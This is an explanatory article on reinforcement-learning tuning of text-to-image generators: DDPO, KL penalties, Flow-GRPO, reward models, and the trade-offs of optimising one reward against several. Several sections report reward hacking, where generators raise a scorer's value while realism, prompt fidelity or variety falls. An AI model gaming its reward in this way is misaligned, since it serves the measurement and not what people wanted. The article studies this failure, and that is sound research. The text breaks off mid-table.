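# Single-reward reinforcement learning for image generators and the case for tuning on several objectives

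## How an image generator is trained on a reward

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Imagen or DALL-E, produces an image from a written prompt. Developers build such a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large collection of captioned pictures, from which it learns what images with a given caption tend to look like. They then tune it, and many now use reinforcement learning for this stage, a form of machine learning that trains a system by scoring its attempts. The model generates several images, a scoring program gives each a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely.

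Generators need this further training because pretraining rewards only resemblance to the training data, much of which is not what users want. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list the usual faults: wrong counts and colours, explicit or violent imagery that sometimes appears unprompted, blur and visible artefacts. These faults involve different qualities. Prompt fidelity is how far an image shows the objects, counts, attributes and relations the prompt asks for. Harmlessness is the absence of content the developer has ruled out, such as sexual, violent or hateful imagery. People also care whether a picture looks realistic or attractive, and whether ten pictures of the same prompt differ from one another. Most tuning methods nevertheless use a single number, the reward, which can rise while a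 quality it leaves out gets worse. Researchers have proposed various methods that handle several objectives at once, and nearly all of them modify the procedure described below.

### From noise to a picture

The generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. To train a diffusion model, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real picture, x₀, until after T rounds only noise, x_T, remains. A neural network receives the noisy versions together with the caption c and learns to predict the added noise, which amounts to predicting a slightly cleaner version. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt and applies the network repeatedly until the picture is clean. Many systems do all this on a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels, to save computation.

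Each denoising step in a diffusion model involves chance. The network supplies an average, and the program draws the next version of the picture, xₜ₋₁, from a bell curve of fixed width around it. We can therefore compute the exact probability of a single step, but not of a finished picture, because that would require adding up the countless routes from noise to that picture. The mathematics of tuning is largely a way of working around this problem.

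### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes problems that unfold over time as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state, a policy (a rule that may involve chance) selects an action, and the action leads to the next state. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes image generation this way in a method called denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the diffusion model itself. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score r(x₀, c) of the finished image.

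The gain from this description is that the update needs only the probabilities of single steps, which are available, and not the probability of the whole picture. The direction in which to change the model's parameters is

E [ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

where E stands for an average over pictures the model has just made. The term ∇ log p is the change that would make the step just taken more probable. Multiplying it by the score means that every step on the way to a high-scoring picture gets a strong push towards being repeated. The older alternative, reward-weighted regression, treats the whole picture as a single action and repeats ordinary training on the model's own output, giving more weight to pictures with better scores. It has to replace the picture's probability with an approximation. Black and colleagues compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards, and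 DDPO reached higher scores on all of them.

The formula uses only the score's numerical value, so nobody needs to know how the scorer works or differentiate through it. The scorer can be a neural network or a routine that measures file size after JPEG compression. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size as a reward, then predicted aesthetic quality, and then the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the picture. This last reward made pictures follow prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much more closely. The pretrained model had never succeeded at that prompt, so training on it alone would have given the algorithm nothing to reinforce. The improvement carried over from other prompts in the training set.

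In practice, raw scores work poorly as a training signal. If every image scores between 5 and 8, every update tries to make the sampled images more likely, and with only a few hundred samples per update, noise obscures the differences between their scores. Black and colleagues therefore kept a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, then subtracted the mean from each new score and divided by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better an image scored than others made from the same prompt. Its sign determines whether the update makes the image more or less likely, and its magnitude determines by how much.

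Since the only score comes at the end, all the steps that led to one picture share one advantage. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Better Alignment* that this is crude, because early steps fix the layout, middle steps the style and late steps the details. If a picture has a good layout but a badly drawn hand, all three stages get the same signal. They train the last steps first, extend the training backwards, and compare pictures that branch off from the same half-finished state. The reward is still a single score for the finished image.

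### The penalty for leaving the original model

DDPO had no term to hold the model near its starting point. Black and colleagues inspected the results by hand and kept the last version before the pictures deteriorated. A parallel 2023 project, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, built a restraint into the objective, one already common in the tuning of language models:

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

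Here p is the distribution of images from the tuned model and q the distribution from the original. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the tuned model's images. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the tuned model concentrates on images the original would rarely make. The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

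The objective has an exact ideal solution, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give in their tutorial:

ideal(x | c) = q(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

The ideal distribution is the original one with each image's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives a version with β set to 1. Moving the penalty inside the average turns the objective into the average of r − β log(p/q). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) and collecting the logarithms gives β log Z − β KL(p ‖ ideal). The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals the ideal distribution.

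Under this formula, two images with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the original model. If one image scores higher than another by d, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β), which is about 7.4 for a one-point lead when β is 0.5. A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring images. An image the original model could never produce remains impossible. The penalty discourages all changes to the model alike, with no separate protection for prompt fidelity or harmlessness, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

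Training cannot apply the penalty in this form, since computing the KL divergence between finished images requires their probabilities. Fan and colleagues proved that this divergence is never greater than the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and they penalised that sum instead. The sum takes little computation because, when both models draw from bell curves of equal width, the divergence at one step is the squared distance between their averages, divided by twice the variance. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) still presents this substitution as the usual practice.

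Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a scorer trained on human judgements. When they tuned the model on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" without the penalty, it produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Adding the penalty kept both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score high. On 183 varied prompts, the penalised version raised the average ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. The rabbit comparison is weak evidence that the penalty itself helps, because it covers only one prompt. Black and colleagues used no penalty and scored above DPOK's published figures on all four of its single-prompt tests, though on one of them ("four wolves in the park") the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They also cited earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty might achieve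 no more than stopping the training early.

### Flow models and GRPO

The 2023 methods relied on the randomness in each diffusion step. Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are flow models, which lack it. A flow model learns from straight-line mixtures of a picture and noise, xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₁ is now the pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns a velocity, the direction from picture to noise at each point, and generates a picture by following the velocity backwards from pure noise. Because no step is random, the same starting noise always gives the same picture, which leaves reinforcement learning with little variety to learn from and no usable step probabilities.

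Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put the randomness back. Their sampler replaces each deterministic step with

x_{t+Δt} = xₜ + [ v + (σ²/2t)·(xₜ + (1 − t)·v) ]·Δt + σ·√Δt·ε

where v is the network's velocity, ε is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. (Generation runs from noise to picture, so Δt is negative.) The added noise alone would make the half-finished images too spread out. The term with σ²/2t compensates for it, so that at every value of t the images have, as a group, the same distribution as in the original deterministic process. Over 40 steps, pictures from the noisy and the deterministic sampler look the same to the eye. The noise level needs some care: too little slows learning, and far too much ruins the pictures, at which point all rewards drop to zero and training fails. DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, makes the same kind of conversion, according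 to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025).

With step probabilities available again, Liu and colleagues could apply Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm from the training of language models. For each prompt the model makes a group of G images (24 in their experiments), and the advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

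Comparing scores within the group replaces the second neural network that older algorithms train to predict the expected score, which saves memory. But when all images in a group score the same, the comparison provides no information about the reward.

The update then raises or lowers the probability of each denoising step according to the advantage A, within limits. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that made the picture. GRPO maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, minus the KL penalty. Here ε is a small constant, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. Once a step with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as probable as it was, making it more probable does not increase the clipped term. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if each batch of pictures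 is used for only one update, ρ is always 1, so clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty restrains the model.

Liu and colleagues also found that training works with low-quality pictures. They used 10 denoising steps during training and the normal 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step pictures have smeared details and shifted colours, but the advantage depends only on comparisons within a group, so the best of a set of equally smeared pictures can still be identified.

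Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, raised its score from 0.63 to 0.95. Some of what it learned carried over to new cases: when trained on prompts with two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. These experiments are also the better evidence on the KL penalty. The GenEval score reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but the results differed on two held-out metrics, which were used to judge the model but not to train it. On a separate set of prompts, DeQA, a measure of low-level image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44 without the penalty and rose to 1.03 with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalised model took longer but reached the same reward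 with its quality intact.

When the generator was tuned instead on PickScore, a scorer of general human preference, quality held up without the penalty, perhaps because PickScore overlaps with the held-out metrics. But variety collapsed, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures in one style. The penalty prevented this. However, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, observe that a penalty on the steps penalizes changes to them even when the finished images have the same distribution as before. They keep the penalty but add a term that acts directly on the finished images, and report up to 29% more diversity at the same reward.

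Step-by-step training is no longer the fastest option. Passaro and colleagues describe a newer family of methods that skip the step probabilities and apply the ordinary flow-training loss to the model's own images, weighting each image by its advantage. Papers on these methods report training up to about 50 times faster than step-by-step training. Preference optimization, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known version, trains on pairs of better and worse images, without sampling and scoring during training. In comparisons by Liu and colleagues, Flow-GRPO outperformed DPO, including a variant that refreshed its pairs from the model's current output.

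### What the common rewards measure

None of these algorithms depends on a particular reward. Some scorers apply fixed rules, while others, called reward models, are trained to stand in for human judgement. To make a reward model, researchers show people two images for the same prompt, record which they prefer, and fit a network to give the preferred image the higher score. Several scorers build on CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into lists of numbers that lie close together when the image and text match.

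| Reward | How it works | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | CLIP-type network fitted to people's choices between images | General human preference |
| PickScore | Network fitted to a large set of human pairwise comparisons | General preference, with prompt fidelity and visual quality mixed together |
| ImageReward | Network fitted to human assessments of images with their prompts | Prompt fidelity, visual quality and harmlessness in one score |
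| CLIPScore | Similarity of CLIP's encodings of prompt and image | Broad match between picture and text |
| Aesthetic score | Linear formula on CLIP's encoding of the image, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10 | Attractiveness, regardless of the prompt |
| GenEval | Object detector plus rules | Whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position |
| Text rendering (OCR) | Text recognition, then a count of wrong characters | Whether lettering in the image matches the prompt |
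| Safety classifier | Network that estimates the probability of ruled-out content | Harmlessness, for the categories in its training data |

The rule-based rewards are the easiest to inspect. For counting, Liu and colleagues use 1 − |N drawn − N requested| / N requested, so an image with three giraffes instead of the requested four scores 0.75. For lettering, they count the fewest single-character edits needed to correct the text, divide by the length of the requested text, and subtract the result from 1, with a floor of zero. A sign that reads OPEM instead of OPEN also scores 0.75.

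Fitted scorers are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues chose ImageReward because it tracked human judgement better than CLIP did, but a picture can score low on ImageReward because it is ugly, unfaithful to the prompt or offensive, and the score does not show which. The scorers also use very different scales. On one set of prompts, the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averages 22.34 on PickScore, 5.39 on the aesthetic score and 0.87 on ImageReward, which makes it harder to combine the scores in a weighted sum.

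### Four images of one prompt

A hypothetical example shows how the advantage works when the reward covers only part of what people want. A model generates four images from one prompt. Images A and B match the prompt and have a fidelity of 1, while C and D don't match it and have a fidelity of 0. The developer trains the model on the aesthetic score alone.

| Image | Fidelity | Aesthetic score | Advantage (aesthetics only) |
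|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −1.07 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5.5 | −0.53 |
| D | 0 | 7.5 | +1.60 |

The average aesthetic score is 6, so the four images deviate from it by −1, 0, −0.5 and +1.5. The squares of these deviations average 0.875, and the square root of that is 0.935. This is the population standard deviation, which *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses in its definition of GRPO. Dividing each deviation by 0.935 gives the last column. The calculation does not use the fidelity column, so the update pushes D up the most even though D does not follow the prompt. It pushes A down the most, although A is faithful, and does not push B either way, although B is also faithful and looks better than A.

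A KL penalty weakens this effect but doesn't change its direction. Suppose the original model produced only these four images, each equally often, so that half its output was faithful. With β at 1, the ideal solution gives D 69% of the output and the two faithful images a combined 21%. With β at 5, D gets 33% and the faithful images keep 45%. But the average aesthetic score rises only to 6.2, compared with 6.9 when β is 1, so the developer preserves fidelity by giving up most of the improvement that the training was for.

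The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Among the four images, it consists of B and D. A is not on it because B is just as faithful and has a higher aesthetic score, and C is not on it because B beats it on both scores. Neither B nor D beats the other on both, so the choice between them depends on how many aesthetic points a faithful picture is worth. Whole models can be compared in the same way, using each model's average fidelity and average aesthetic score.

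## Why most methods optimise a single number

A training run on the four example images has to favour either B or D. In a survey revised in May 2026, Lamba and colleagues find that most existing work settles such choices by optimising one reward at a time or adding several into one score. Improving one quality, such as safety, can then worsen another, such as prompt fidelity. This practice stems from the mathematics, the available data and researchers' convenience.

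### What the algorithms and the data require

Policy-gradient methods, such as DDPO and GRPO, scale each update by the advantage, which must therefore be a single number. If an image is above average on aesthetics but below average on fidelity, its two scores would push the model in opposite directions, so someone has to decide how to combine them. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use step probabilities, but it still needs one reward between 0 and 1 for each image, which it treats as the probability that the image is good. DPO uses no scores, but it needs one winner for each pair of images, so whoever picks the winner has to weigh the qualities against each other.

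The popular reward models also come from data with one verdict per pair. Ma and colleagues give the usual loss. When people preferred image A to image B, training minimises

−log σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability, so a one-point lead for A predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. The formula does not include the raters' reasons. If a rater prefers an attractive picture of three giraffes to a plain picture of the requested four, the loss raises the attractive picture's score, and thousands of such choices determine how much a missing giraffe lowers a score. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons and the second version of HPS on 798,090.

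A developer who trains on PickScore alone is already training on a mixture of prompt fidelity and visual quality. Raters' choices determine the proportions, which are averages over people, but Lamba and colleagues point out that two users can reasonably want different colours or styles for the same prompt.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes reward models built from separate sets of human preferences, each aimed at one quality. This requires a new round of human judgements for every quality, whereas anyone can use ImageReward because it is open source.

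Summing the rewards also takes less computation. The developer runs all the scorers, adds their outputs and computes one gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. Keeping K rewards separate normally means computing K gradients, each with its own pass back through the network. Clipping aside, the update is proportional to the advantage, so adding those gradients in fixed proportions gives the same result as adding the advantages first. The extra work is worthwhile only if the algorithm combines the gradients in some other way. Saving computation is also a weaker reason than it was, because *MARBLE* (2026), a method that balances separate gradients, reports nearly the training speed of a weighted sum.

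### Convenience

Researchers proposing a new algorithm need a clear comparison with existing methods, and a single score provides one. Zheng and colleagues reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Their headline figure, up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO, depends on plotting one score against time for each method. If each method led on a different score, researchers would have to decide how to weight the scores before they could name a winner.

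Developers may also favour a weighted sum because it lets them avoid stating their priorities, though this motive is harder to document. The weights do imply priorities, since with weights of 1 and 0.1, ten points on the second scorer count as much as one on the first. But the scorers use such different scales that a reader can infer little from the ratio about how much prompt fidelity the developer would give up for a prettier picture, or how much of either for a safer one.

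### The obstacles and the place of safety

Lamba and colleagues list four obstacles to tuning on several objectives. First, rewards are hard to balance because they differ in scale and in how often they apply, and a weighted sum can still let a model raise its aesthetic score by departing slightly from the prompt. Second, training on one objective after another risks forgetting, the loss of earlier gains. Third, evaluation has to cover several axes, with either a combined metric or a Pareto front. Fourth, people accept some trade-offs and not others, and that judgement is hard to build into a reward. For example, a slight loss of sharpness may be fine if it makes the pictures safe.

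Of the 21 tuning methods that Lamba and colleagues compare, only two explicitly train for safety. AlignGuard applies a DPO-style loss to pairs in which one image is safer than the other, and Focus-N-Fix changes how the model draws the regions of an image that a detector has flagged. Lamba and colleagues also mark TDPO-R "yes" for safety, but for its resistance to reward hacking, which is a different property. They describe about ten others, including Flow-GRPO, as able to accommodate safety given a suitable reward or suitable data. That is true of almost any algorithm that accepts an arbitrary score, and it does not show how adding safety would affect prompt fidelity.

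The table is a selection of methods, so two in 21 is not an estimate for the whole field. It also covers research algorithms, not finished products, whose developers can block prompts or filter images outside the model. It still supports the narrower conclusion that the methods researchers most often build on were designed and tested without a harmlessness reward.

### An early exception

The table omits *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), in which Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues had already tuned one model, Stable Diffusion 2, for human preference, composition and fairness. For preference, they used ImageReward on 1.5 million prompts from real users. For composition, they wrote more than a million prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado" and rewarded an object detector's average confidence that both objects were present, whether or not the apple was next to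 the avocado.

The fairness reward applies to a set of images, since no single portrait can be diverse. The model made 16 images for a prompt, a classifier sorted them into four skin tones, and the reward was minus the imbalance:

imbalance = √( Σ (share of each tone − 1/4)² )

The imbalance is 0 if the images divide evenly among the four tones, 0.5 if they divide evenly between two of them, and 0.87 if all 16 have the same tone.

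In each round of training, Zhang and colleagues took the three tasks in turn. They drew prompts for one task, generated images, scored them with that task's reward alone and updated the model before moving to the next. Each round ended with a step of ordinary training on captioned pictures, which helped to prevent over-optimisation. Each image received only one of the three rewards, so they never had to add the rewards up, and the method still used one number per update. The rewards could still conflict, but only through the parameters they shared. The amount of training on each task partly determined how much its reward influenced the model, as a weight would in a sum.

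| Model | ImageReward (higher is better) | Object detection (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Tuned for preference only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Tuned for composition only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Tuned for skin-tone diversity only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| Tuned for all three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

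The joint model was the only tuned model to improve on all three measures. Tuning for preference alone made the skin tones less balanced, and tuning for diversity alone lowered both of the other scores. Zhang and colleagues report that the joint model achieved over 80% of each specialist's performance, but that figure includes what the untuned model could already do. The joint model's improvement over Stable Diffusion 2 was 84% of the specialist's in preference, 66% in composition and 77% in diversity. Its skin-tone imbalance of 0.499 is about what a model would get by drawing only two of the four skin tones.

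Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that joint training on three rewards was feasible in early 2024, with millions of prompts and 128 high-end GPUs. Black and colleagues had used at most 398 prompts. The experiment doesn't show that training on the rewards in turn is better than adding them, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on a weighted sum for comparison. None of the three rewards measured harmful content.

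### Specialists, stages and sums

Developers who have several rewards but an algorithm that accepts only one number usually train a separate model for each reward, train one model on the rewards one after another, or add the rewards up.

Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train three separate models, one each for object composition, lettering and human preference. No single model achieved all the reported results, so a user who wanted a well-composed poster with correct lettering would have to choose between two models.

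Zheng and colleagues trained a single model on five rewards in stages. They began with PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS on a broad collection of users' prompts, then moved on to GenEval and text rendering. They used stages because the rewards need different prompts. Checking a count requires a prompt that specifies a number, and checking lettering requires one that specifies the text. They compared the result with Liu and colleagues' specialist models.

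| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on text rendering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards in stages | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

The staged model nearly matches each rule-based specialist on that specialist's own test and beats the PickScore specialist. The specialists were trained with a different algorithm, so some of this performance may come from the algorithm rather than the staged schedule. The model also did well on three held-out metrics: the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. But all three are learned scorers of quality or preference, much like those in its first stage, and none specifically tests for harmlessness.

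Training in stages carries the risk of forgetting. The updates in a later stage depend only on the later reward, and they change the same parameters that produced the earlier gains. If a change improves lettering and spoils composition, nothing in the lettering reward counts against it. The KL penalty gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose a developer trains on reward r₁ and then on r₂, each time penalising distance from the original model q. The ideal result of the second stage is proportional to

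q · exp(r₂/β)

and r₁ has vanished from it. The penalty even pulls the model back towards a state in which it had not yet learned the first task. The developer can instead measure distance from the model that the first stage produced. If both stages reach their ideal, the result is then proportional to

q · exp(r₁/β) · exp(r₂/β) = q · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

which is exactly the ideal for training on the sum of the two rewards. In theory, then, a sequence of stages either discards the earlier reward or turns into a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the penalty in each stage. Real training stops well short of the ideal, so the order and length of the stages matter a great deal.

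Developers have to set that schedule by hand. *MARBLE* reports that in the staged version of DiffusionNFT, they choose the order of the rewards, the number of steps in each stage and the prompts, and often have to return to earlier rewards after introducing a new one. The schedule therefore grows with the number of rewards. Zhang and colleagues' rotation is the extreme case, because it returns to every reward in each round of training so that the model does not go long without training on any one task.

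Adding the rewards up avoids the schedule, and developers of large models have adopted this method or something close to it. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter generator from the Chinese retailer JD, tuned with Flow-GRPO. The researchers used several reward models, including one for aesthetics and one for the match between image and text, but their formula for the advantage contains a single reward R, and they give no weights for this stage. They do report how they weighted human raters' scores when picking images for an earlier stage of training, with 50% for aesthetics, 30% for density of information and 20% for purity of style. They don't name harmlessness among the rewards, though they removed sexual and similar images from the training data. They say that using several rewards improved both visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt, but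 their benchmark tables compare the finished model with other systems and don't isolate the effect of the rewards.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) combines two of the practices. Its text-to-image rewards cover prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits, with weights adjusted by category. The developers trained separate models for generating and editing images, then merged them by training one student model to reproduce the velocities of both. The final model scored 78 points higher than the base model in a text-to-image arena, where ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and 93 points higher in an image-editing arena.

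Ma and colleagues regard this system as a step beyond single-reward prototypes, and it does use more scorers. But Lamba and colleagues' description still fits most of the field if "single reward" means the reward used in the update. By late 2026, that reward is often one scalar built from several scores. Under equal weights, an image with 0.9 for aesthetics and 0.3 for fidelity then has the same total as an image with 0.6 for both, so the algorithm reinforces the two equally.

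## What training on one reward does to the other qualities

Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without a rise, or with a fall, in what the developer wanted the reward to measure. *GARDO* (2025), a method for preventing it in image generators, starts from a formal definition. Write J(π, R) for the average reward R of the images that a model π produces. Let R be the true reward, which stands for what people actually want, and R̃ the score that training uses. Reward hacking occurs when

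J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

where π_ref is the original model. In other words, a model with the best possible training score can be worse, by the true standard, than the model that training started from.

The definition covers two failures that need different remedies. A reward can measure its target badly, as when HPS scores an over-saturated picture higher than people would. It can also measure its target well but leave out other qualities. Text recognition is a good way to check whether a sign reads OPEN, but it gives an ugly picture the top score if the lettering is correct. *GARDO* reports that image quality fell in this way when Flow-GRPO raised its text-rendering score. A more accurate preference scorer would help with the first failure, but a more accurate text recogniser would not help with the second.

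### One generator, four reward settings

The most detailed study of these failures is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026). They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Unlike a diffusion model, it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, so the results may not carry over exactly to Stable Diffusion or FLUX. They trained it separately on HPS, on an object detector, on a prompt-match scorer, and on HPS plus the detector. The prompt-match scorer is a language model that can read images, fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scorers during each run.

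Training mostly improved the scores closest to the reward. When the reward was the detector or the prompt-match scorer, that score kept rising, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. When the reward was HPS, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, but the detector and prompt-match scores fell. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (a measure of prompt fidelity) were never used as rewards, and none rose consistently. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains. A seven-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same general pattern.

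Each reward also produced a recognisable style. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours that often looked unreal, and it made objects less accurate. Adding the detector did not fix the over-saturation. Training on the detector or the prompt-match scorer alone produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the centre. These images matched the prompt better but were less varied and realistic.

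All four settings produced badly formed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers could detect such artifacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts. A scorer earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

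| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-match scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
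| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA fall within that range, while MANIQA and the aesthetic score fall below it, so they tended to score the flawed image higher. The detector and the prompt-match scorer gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs and were right roughly three times in four on the rest. Their main problem is that they do not measure artifacts, whereas HPS is meant to reflect human preferences, so it should penalise artifacts such as a third arm.

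For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", a clean image scored 0.23 on HPS and 0.60 on prompt match, while a flawed one scored 0.29 and 1.0. The detector gave both 0.9. A training algorithm that compared these two images would learn to make images more like the flawed one if its reward were HPS or prompt match, and would learn nothing from the pair if its reward were the detector's score.

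### Adding a reward for artifacts

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It asks an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and computes

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. Hong and colleagues did not retrain the vision-language model. They improved the question with an automatic search that repeatedly collected the images the current wording got wrong, generated revised wordings and kept the best. The example they give of a final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate surrealism.

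The search needed only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues do not state whether they kept these apart from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% may be too high for new images. Better evidence comes from adding ArtifactReward to the training runs and testing the resulting generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some world knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

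| Janus-Pro trained on | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt-match scorer | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
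| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

In the smaller model, training on any one reward improved all three qualities. Training on the detector, which does not measure beauty, raised GPT-4o's aesthetics rating from 0.379 to 0.440, although the learned aesthetic score fell during that run. These results limit the claim that training on one reward harms the other qualities. They also show that whether a quality appears to rise or fall, and by how much, can depend on the judge and the prompts. GPT-4o may also misjudge images, but the learned aesthetic score had favoured the flawed image in most of the 202 pairs, so a fall in that score alone is weak evidence that the pictures got worse.

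The larger model started with higher ratings. Training it on HPS raised aesthetics but lowered consistency and realism below the base model's levels, and training it on the detector lowered realism. Training it on the prompt-match scorer still improved every quality. A weak generator may gain from almost any sensible reward because its worst pictures are bad in every respect, and trade-offs may appear once those easy gains are gone. Two model sizes are too few to establish this.

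Adding ArtifactReward to HPS in the larger model raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the base model. Consistency rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the base model, and aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582. Adding the detector instead raised consistency to 0.478. A developer who wanted all three qualities would therefore have to keep adding rewards, each of which can lower another quality.

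### Training with and without a KL penalty

Flow-GRPO provides comparable evidence for a flow model. Liu and colleagues compared training with and without the KL penalty for GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. They measured the trained skill on its own test prompts and the other qualities on DrawBench, a separate and more varied set of prompts.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
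|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
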